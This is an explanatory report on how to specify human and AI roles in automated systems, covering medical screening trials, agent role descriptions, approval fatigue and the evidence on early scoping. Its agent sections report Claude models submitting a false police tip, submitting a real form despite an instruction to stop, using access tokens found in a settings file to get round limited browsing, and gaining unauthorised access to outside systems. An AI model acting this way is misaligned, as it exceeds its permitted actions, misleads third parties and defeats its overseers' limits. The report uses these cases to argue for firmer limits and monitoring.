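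In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries gave similar advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. The agencies write that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems, and that people remain responsible for safety. They also tell companies to consider whether AI is the right solution before adopting it.

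### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Two medical projects show how much depends on the work around a model. In 2018 and 2019, Google tried out software in Thailand that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The software had matched specialists' accuracy in earlier tests. Nurses at the clinics normally photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, and the results could take up to ten weeks. The software could produce a result in minutes.

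In a study published in 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics. Few of the clinics had a room that staff could darken, so many photographs were too poor for the software. In the first six months, the software rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21 per cent. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads, and a two-hour outage at one clinic halved the number of patients screened that day.

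It was sensible for the software to reject blurred photographs, but the study protocol treated a rejection as a reason to refer the patient to a specialist. Some patients would have had to travel to a distant hospital and miss work, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Nurses had to retake pictures, explain the study and justify these referrals, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. The plan specified what the software would do with clear images but did not allow enough for how many would be unclear and how much work those would create.

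The researchers were there partly to find such problems, and they changed the protocol so that specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records. The model itself performed well in a 2022 study by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, which covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. It detected 91 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85 per cent for the specialists who reviewed the images, with a similar rate of false alarms.

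### Mammography in Sweden

The researchers who ran MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, decided in advance who would read each mammogram. In standard European practice, two radiologists read every one. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 but never cleared one by itself. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with higher scores.

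The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of the two arrangements. Hernström and colleagues reported the detection and workload results in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues reported the interval cancers in January 2026. Doctors diagnose interval cancers between a clear screening result and the next round, so these include cancers that the screening missed.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
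|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

With AI, screening found 29 per cent more cancers per woman and needed 44 per cent fewer readings, though some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower, with an uncertainty range from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept any increase below 20 per cent, so the trial supports the claim that the new arrangement is no worse on this measure, but not that it is better.

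MASAI is strong evidence for this division of work, but only under similar conditions. The trial tested one company's software in an established screening programme with mostly experienced radiologists. A hospital that installed a different product, or let the software clear low-scoring exams without a radiologist, would need new evidence.

The two projects are too different to show how much of MASAI's success came from its protocol. For example, Swedish clinics already produced good images, and Google's software might have had little trouble there. But the Swedish protocol specified what would happen to every score and how much reading people would still have to do, while the Thai team had to revise its rule for rejected images after nurses started using the software.

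### A role description for an agent

An AI agent is a model that plans a task and carries it out over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's ordering system. The software in MASAI produced a score and marks on an image, whereas an agent can place an order, make a payment or send a message, and may take a sequence of steps that nobody anticipated.

Suppose the pump station's owner wants an agent to organise maintenance. The role description needs to settle at least six points:

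| Point | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | "Handle maintenance" | Read alarms and stock lists, order parts, book technicians from an approved list; no access to pumps or valves |
| Points of approval | "Approval for important actions" | The duty engineer approves every order above £2,000 and every job on a pump before the agent sends it |
| Who watches | "The control room" | The maintenance planner, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m.; the agent sends nothing at other times |
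| Agents per person | "As workload permits" | No more than two until a trial supports a higher number |
| Who can stop it | "Authorised staff" | The planner or any control room operator, who then takes over its open bookings |
| Who handles reports | "Contact IT" | A named person who can read the agent's log and answers suppliers and technicians the same day |

These entries also define several people's jobs. The planner, for example, can't go to a two-hour meeting unless somebody else watches the agent or the agent stops sending messages.

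Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI covers much of what has to be specified. Companies should first choose suitable uses and limit each agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). They should also define the checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, put technical controls in place, and train the people who use the agents. Mondaq's *New Governance Frameworks Offer A Roadmap For Managing Risks* adds that companies should assess before deployment whether an agent's actions can be reversed.

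Whether an action can be reversed is a useful guide to whether it needs approval. The planner can cancel a technician's booking, but a message telling the technician that a pump is safe to open may be impossible to take back in time. An inexpensive action can therefore need approval more than an expensive one.

Under the framework, companies should also define the responsibilities of everyone involved, inside and outside the organisation, and keep human oversight effective over time, according to a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Agentic AI gets a rules framework*. The framework is voluntary, although the newspaper describes oversight as mandatory. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Singapore added guidance in May 2026 on automation bias, systems with several agents and agents from outside suppliers.

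CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government told parliament in October 2026 that it was still reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for agents. A week later, the government introduced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Tests will be more useful if the company has already written down what its agent is allowed to do.

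### Where limits failed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples of gaps in agents' limits. The company reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites while staff were testing or using them. It considered the real-world impact minimal.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It wrote as someone who recalled seeing a person matching the description near a certain street, although the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the instructions barred actions such as logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

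A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a list of forbidden actions allows anything its writer did not think of. But it would be hard to list the permitted actions for an agent that must work on random websites, which was a reason to run the test on copies of the pages.

An explicit instruction can fail too. In another test, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but several times it submitted the form anyway because it expected another confirmation page. The limit depended on the model recognising the last step. Software that blocked every submission would have worked even when the model got this wrong.

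An AI agent that is blocked from getting a result one way may also find another. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph had been taken. It tried to use a local government's property map, but its ability to click through web pages was limited. It then found access tokens, which work like passwords, in the website's settings file and used them to get the data directly from the server. Someone who reviewed "read this file" and "request this data" separately might have approved both. The role description therefore has to state which results are prohibited, such as obtaining data that normally requires payment, as well as which actions.

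Anthropic says that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. In one, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. The practice version failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model then submitted the real form. The role description should specify what an agent must do when it cannot finish a task, which is usually to stop and tell a named person. At the pump station, an agent that finds no approved technician free at night should report this to the control room and not look for someone else.

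These cases show which kinds of limit a company should test before relying on them. The cases cannot be used to estimate how often agents exceed their limits, because Anthropic described selected incidents rather than a failure rate.

### Do people check what they approve?

Approval points protect a company only if people read the requests before approving them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. We can't tell from this rate alone whether users approved requests without reading them or because the requests were reasonable.

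As they gain experience, users of Claude Code apparently move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Watching and stepping in may be reasonable for software, where a programmer can usually undo a bad change, but it is too late to step in once an agent has sent a false tip to the police.

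An experiment with planted errors provides better evidence on careless approval. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 per cent among the least experienced and about 45 per cent among the most experienced.

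This is compatible with the good results in MASAI, because Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the advice is wrong, while MASAI measured the overall result with software that was usually right. A company that plans to have people supervise an agent needs both kinds of evidence.

A company can run a similar experiment on its own staff by planting bad requests that would do no harm if somebody approved them. If reviewers caught 40 out of 50, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 67 and 89 per cent. The company could then decide whether that is good enough for the action being reviewed, or whether the agent should not be able to take that action.

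### How many agents can one person watch?

The staffing calculation for driverless vehicles also applies to agents, with requests for approval in place of calls for help. If two maintenance agents each send 15 requests an hour and a careful check takes three minutes, the planner has 90 minutes of checking to do every hour. The planner would probably check faster and less carefully, and the company's records would still show a human approval for every action.

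The company could hire a second planner, or it could let the agents make small, reversible bookings without asking and require approval only for large orders and jobs on pumps. If the second option cuts the requests to four an hour from each agent, the checks take 24 minutes of each hour, and the planner has time between checks to look at what the agents are doing. The company would have to accept that some bad bookings will go out.

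People also need to be able to stop an agent without making things worse. If the planner stops the maintenance agent after it books a technician but before it tells the control room, the technician will arrive at the station unannounced. The person who stops the agent therefore needs a list of its unfinished tasks and enough time to deal with them. The multi-government principles for industrial control recommend oversight and fail-safe arrangements so that an AI failure does not disrupt critical operations. The maintenance agent would fit that advice if staff could still organise repairs by telephone, which will be harder if nobody has done so for two years.

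### How long mistakes go unnoticed

Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it. The police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The police's filtering had kept it from investigators but could not identify the sender as an AI agent. The police called the delay unacceptable.

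Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a longer delay. It covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the model did, and found three of the cases, but it missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator, and it led them to the fourth case, which dated from January.

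Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed these and found no further cases as serious. Complete records made the search possible, but either nobody had been assigned to notice the problem when it happened or the arrangement did not work. A search months later is too late to stop an agent or to withdraw a false statement before someone acts on it.

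The company responded partly by changing the limits, cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Search Engine Journal reports that the company's new safeguards blocked every known case when Anthropic tested them. That is a minimum requirement, since the developers knew what to look for, and previously unseen cases would be a harder test.

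The company should decide how quickly it needs to discover each kind of mistake the pump station's agent can make. A duplicate order for a seal can wait for a weekly review, but a message wrongly telling a technician that a pump is isolated may have to be caught within minutes. If nobody can guarantee that at 2 a.m., the agent should not be able to tell technicians that a pump is isolated.

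## Does early scoping make systems safer or cheaper?

Task analyses, workshops and simulator trials cost a project money before it has built anything. People who recommend them expect the project to recover that money through fewer expensive changes later and fewer accidents. Engineers have argued for 50 years about whether early scoping reduces expensive changes and have some data on it, but hardly anyone has measured whether it reduces accidents.

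### The cost-of-change curve

In the CRIOP manual, Johnsen and colleagues use invented amounts to illustrate the saving they expect from making changes early. A change costs 10 to 100 dollars during analysis, 100 to 1,000 dollars in design, 1,000 to 10,000 dollars in construction, and 10,000 to 100,000 dollars once the control room is operating. They also cite five works as evidence that costs rise exponentially in software and construction, but two of the five are mainly about fatal injuries at work.

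Boehm published his findings in 1976 and again in a 1981 textbook, which drew on large software systems at IBM, the defence contractor TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. On the larger projects, the cost of fixing a mistake rose about a hundredfold even before delivery. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced later citations of this increase and found that nearly all led back to that textbook or related work. Nobody had published the individual data points, so other researchers could not check it.

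Boehm later qualified the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, he and Basili (2001) wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design, but only about five times for small, non-critical systems. They added that good architecture reduces the ratio even in large systems by confining most fixes to small modules. That same year, McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, still quoted a range of 50 to 200 times from a 1988 article that Boehm co-wrote.

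Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about such beliefs in software engineering, argues that the evidence behind the curve does not meet any reasonable standard of research. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) reports that one of the studies Boehm used found a 2:1 ratio in the opposite direction. In a mailing-list discussion of the book, *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, Morgan (2018) objected that an unproven claim can still be true.

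Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, using time logs that the developers kept as they worked. They compared how long it took to fix a mistake depending on when the team found it. For mistakes made in the requirements, the times included these:

| Stage at which the team found the mistake | Median time to fix (minutes) | Time exceeded by the slowest tenth (minutes) |
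|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

Fixes took two or three times as long in the last two stages, far less than a hundredfold increase. Even that rise was not statistically significant, because the times varied so much. Only one comparison in the study showed a clear increase, which was threefold.

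This is a good reason to stop quoting the curve as a law, but it is weaker evidence about scoping mistakes. The median project had six people and lasted two months, and the data end before delivery. A requirements mistake that takes 13 minutes to fix is probably a missing detail, because a larger change, such as redesigning a night shift, would take longer. Medians also don't show the rare mistakes that are very expensive. All the projects used a method in which developers review their own work and each other's, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed the method.

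Menzies and colleagues themselves think the effect may persist where a project has to settle a basic architecture early. In their example, changing an aircraft carrier's overall design late may be too expensive, but the navy can still develop the software for the ship's lifts and radar displays in small steps.

### From software to ships and control rooms

Whether the curve applies to a control room depends on whether the change is to software or hardware. Once a supplier has corrected and tested a piece of software, it can copy the correction to every installation, but hardware has to be changed at each one. To bring back physical throttles after the McCain collision, the US Navy had to plan to refit its destroyers one at a time.

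*Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimates the cost of correcting requirements mistakes in systems that combine hardware and software, such as large spacecraft and military aircraft. The NASA-led team estimated that, compared with correcting a mistake in the requirements phase, correcting it costs 3 to 8 times as much in design, 7 to 16 times in manufacturing, 21 to 78 times in integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 times in operation. They used three methods, one of which was based on a hypothetical project. Menzies and colleagues also found that only one of the nine earlier sources in the team's supporting table, Boehm's textbook, contained real project data. Several of the others were made-up examples. The NASA estimates make a steep rise plausible for spacecraft, but the range for operation is so wide that it is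 little help in planning a budget.

The curve fits staffing decisions worst of all. Uber put a second person back in each test car when it resumed road testing after the Tempe crash, probably for about the same wages it would have paid before. Waiting did not make the correction much more expensive, but the crash killed Elaine Herzberg. The argument for scoping operator roles early therefore rests more on preventing harm than on avoiding expensive corrections. Late changes to staffing can still be hard to approve, because the company may already have promised its owners the savings from employing fewer operators.

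Whether an early review saves money depends on how much more a mistake costs to correct after construction. As a rough example, suppose a concept review of the imaginary pump station takes up £30,000 of people's time and finds one mistake, that the remote operator cannot close the outlet valve. Correcting this now costs £5,000. If it would cost five times as much after construction, the review saves £20,000, which is less than the review cost. At ten times as much, it saves £45,000 and pays for itself. The break-even ratio is seven, which lies between Boehm and Basili's figures for small and large systems. CRIOP's thousandfold rise would put the late correction at £5 million, which is implausibly high for a valve motor.

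A review that found three such mistakes would break even at a ratio of three. The calculation also leaves out the fuel that could reach the river before anyone noticed the problem. That loss might outweigh all the other costs, but it is much harder to estimate.

### What the Unified Bridge shows

Norwegian researchers often cite the Unified Bridge, a ship's bridge by Rolls-Royce Marine (now part of Kongsberg Maritime), as proof that working with users early succeeds. Ocean Autonomy's *When technology takes the night watch* reports that, according to these researchers, seafarers took part from the start of the concept phase.

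The designers were tackling a real problem. A conventional ship's bridge may contain up to 35 types of equipment, often from different suppliers and with different controls. In 2009 the supply ship Big Orange XVIII hit an offshore platform in the North Sea because its captain, who had just taken a phone call, did not realise the autopilot was still on.

For its new ship's bridge, Rolls-Royce worked out which equipment officers needed within reach and moved the rest, such as the original panels for the searchlights and window wipers, further away. Officers could still operate these from a touch screen, and they could silence all alarms from one place. Maritime Professional's *Rolls-Royce Bridge Awarded for Ergonomic Design* describes how the company made mock-ups from cardboard and sticky notes, then from polystyrene, before building a full-scale plastic replica, which it showed in Oslo in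 May 2011. Users' comments on the replica influenced the next prototypes, and the first ship with the new bridge sailed in August 2014.

The published field evidence comes from two supply ships. In *Chasing the end-user perspective in bridge design*, Danielsen, Bjørneseth and Vik report that one of them spent three days on one ship and four on the other, watching and interviewing eight officers. The officers found the bridge user-friendly and well arranged but suggested some improvements.

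That is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group. The researchers asked officers how the bridge compared with others they had worked on, but did not observe a conventional bridge or measure errors, workload or accidents. The officers had worked on these ships for one to four years, and Danielsen and colleagues acknowledge that people may stop noticing faults they have adapted to. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with the manufacturer, although the one who went to sea was not. The study also did not separate the effects of the early work from those of later testing or of replacing many suppliers with one.

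### Two drilling projects and a review of successes

*Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023) examines two projects to automate offshore drilling, one of which also put robots on the drill floor. It is based on interviews with 27 people, including operators, suppliers, managers and human factors specialists.

The specialists said that projects often leave human factors to the last 10 per cent of the work, when it is too late to change the basic design. Some suppliers' staff thought nobody would need training once robots arrived, and companies had sent untrained people offshore to use the systems. Operators sometimes left suitable automation unused because they did not understand it. In an earlier project, a company developed a pipe-handling robot without involving the drilling crew enough. The crew refused to use it, and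 the company had to send it back to shore.

The interviews by Holen and colleagues are better evidence of how projects neglect operators than of whether involving them early saves money or prevents accidents. One of the two projects they studied involved users early, but they did not compare the projects' budgets, delays or accidents. They also report an anecdote from a third project, in which a company bought a robot and then shipped it home. The company clearly wasted money, but they do not report what the robot cost, and the anecdote does not establish what early involvement would have saved.

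In a review of petroleum research, *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations*, Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues (2025) cite a more expensive case, in which a company involved users too little during design and implementation. They say this led to the evacuation of an oil and gas platform, which then stayed closed for several months. Months of lost production would cost far more than workshops, but one case does not show how often workshops prevent such a loss.

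For the review, the researchers looked for designs that had worked well. From a search in November 2022, they selected nine petroleum articles, five of them conference papers, and collected the practices recommended in them. The researchers stress writing a thorough concept of operations and bringing in the right expertise before design begins. Most of their advice on the concept of operations comes from a single 2013 conference paper.

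Selecting only successful projects creates the reverse of the problem with accident studies, which cover only systems that failed. Even if all the successful projects had a concept of operations, many unsuccessful ones may have had one too. Saghafian and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on specific design interventions.

### Has anyone calculated the return?

Calculating a return on investment requires the cost of the early work, the number of problems it prevents, and what those problems would have cost. The NASA estimates cover only the last of these, and for requirements mistakes in general, so they do not show what human factors work returns in aerospace. Menzies and colleagues describe Royce's account of a missile defence system with a million lines of code, in which a design change took about twice the effort of a change made in coding or testing. Boehm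 attributed this modest ratio to removing the main risks in the architecture early, but there was no comparable project that skipped that work, so the account does not show how much it saved.

The 14 design experts whom Vatn and colleagues interviewed were sure that poor design costs more in the end, both in daily operation and through accidents. The researchers noted, however, that calculations showing real savings seemed to be lacking. They also reported that good designs can struggle commercially because shipyards concentrate on costs, and a new ship's bridge is expensive to produce while volumes are low. The yard pays more at the start, while the shipowner and crew get most of the benefit.

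Boehm and Basili come closer to estimating a return, but for dependable software rather than human factors. Using a cost model based on 161 projects, they estimate that highly dependable software costs about 50 per cent more to develop but is cheaper to maintain. Over a typical life, its total cost is about the same as that of less dependable software, before counting the cost of failures. In a billing system where failures are expensive, they estimate that the less dependable software would cost about three times as much to own. Work on operator roles might save money in the same way, but a model of software costs cannot show that it does.

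### Specifying first or learning by trial

Some engineers would rather start small and learn from use than specify a whole system in advance, because early requirements can be wrong. The detailed specification for London's ambulance dispatch system, for example, wrongly assumed that crews would take whichever vehicle the computer chose. Finalizing it earlier would not have corrected that assumption.

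Boehm and Basili estimate that software projects spend 40 to 50 per cent of their effort on avoidable rework, but they regard some rework as unavoidable. People often discover what they need from an interactive system only by trying a prototype, and managers should not treat every resulting change as a defect. New needs also kept emerging in the drilling project that involved users early, and people in the project said it was important that they did not have a fixed-price contract. Under a fixed price, each new need can lead to an argument about who pays for it.

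Small trials also help with the envisioned world problem, because they let analysts watch some of the new work before all of it exists. The Unified Bridge's designers could move a cardboard lever in a few minutes, with no risk of running a ship aground.

When a system is tried out on a public road or a working fuel site, the operator's role has to be workable from the first day, even if the software is unfinished. In its Tempe testing, Uber expected its software to make mistakes, corrected them and tried again. It relied on the operator to keep those mistakes from hurting anyone.

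The pump station's owner could divide its decisions in this way before a three-month trial:

| Settle before the trial starts | Leave open until the trial has produced results |
|---|---|
| Who stops the pumps, and how they will know they must | Layout of the screens |
| That the attendant stays on site and can overrule the control room | Whether the attendant's job can end |
| How many stations the remote operator supervises during the trial | How many one person could supervise later |
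| What happens if the data link fails | Which further functions to automate |
| Which events end the trial immediately | Alarm limits for routine faults |

The attendant makes this trial safe but also less informative, because the remote operator may be coping only with the attendant's help. The company could ask the attendant to stay silent unless there is danger and to write down everything the control room misses. Even then, a trial at one station would not show what happens when six stations raise alarms at once, just as smaller power cuts had not shown Waymo what would happen in the larger one in San Francisco.

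Boehm and Basili's account of avoidable rework supports this division. They name two major sources, hastily specified requirements and designs for normal conditions that the team had to extend late to cover abnormal ones. A team can usually adjust a screen after a trial, but adding a safe response to a lost data link may mean changing the equipment, the staffing and the contract together.

### A comparison that could settle it

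Ideally, researchers would take many similar projects, randomly choose which ones get a thorough concept stage, and follow them all for years. Without random assignment, they would credit early scoping with the effects of good management in general, because companies that consult operators early are probably also better at training and maintenance.

Accidents are too rare to make this practical. Danielsen and colleagues cite 27 collisions from 2001 to 2011 in which supply ships and similar vessels hit Norwegian offshore facilities. If about 250 such vessels were at work, each would have had a collision about once every 100 years on average. Suppose a better bridge halved that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 450 ships with each bridge design for ten years, by which time both designs would be out of date.

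Cost is easier to measure than safety, but companies rarely share the data. Menzies and colleagues could not obtain the raw figures behind most earlier studies, and they had to keep their own projects anonymous. A company also has little reason to run half its projects in a way it believes is worse just to test a method. Morgan says many claims in software engineering remain unproven partly because proper trials are difficult and expensive.

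Simulators offer a more realistic test. One team could design a control room after a full concept stage, another could design it without one, and operators could face the same emergencies in both. If half the crews closed a valve in time in one room and 80 per cent did so in the other, about 40 crews per room would usually be enough to detect the difference. This would show which room was better, but the better room might have had more talented designers. Researchers would need several pairs of teams to rule that out, and few companies will pay for ten designs of the same room.

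A company with 20 similar pump stations to automate could run a cheaper test by choosing ten at random for a full concept stage, then comparing the two groups on unanswered alarms, unplanned site visits, and the number and cost of later changes. Lessons from the first ten would probably spread to the others, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. But if the company also recorded when each mistake arose, when somebody found it and what it cost to correct, it would have a cost curve based on its own pump stations instead of on software from the 1970s.
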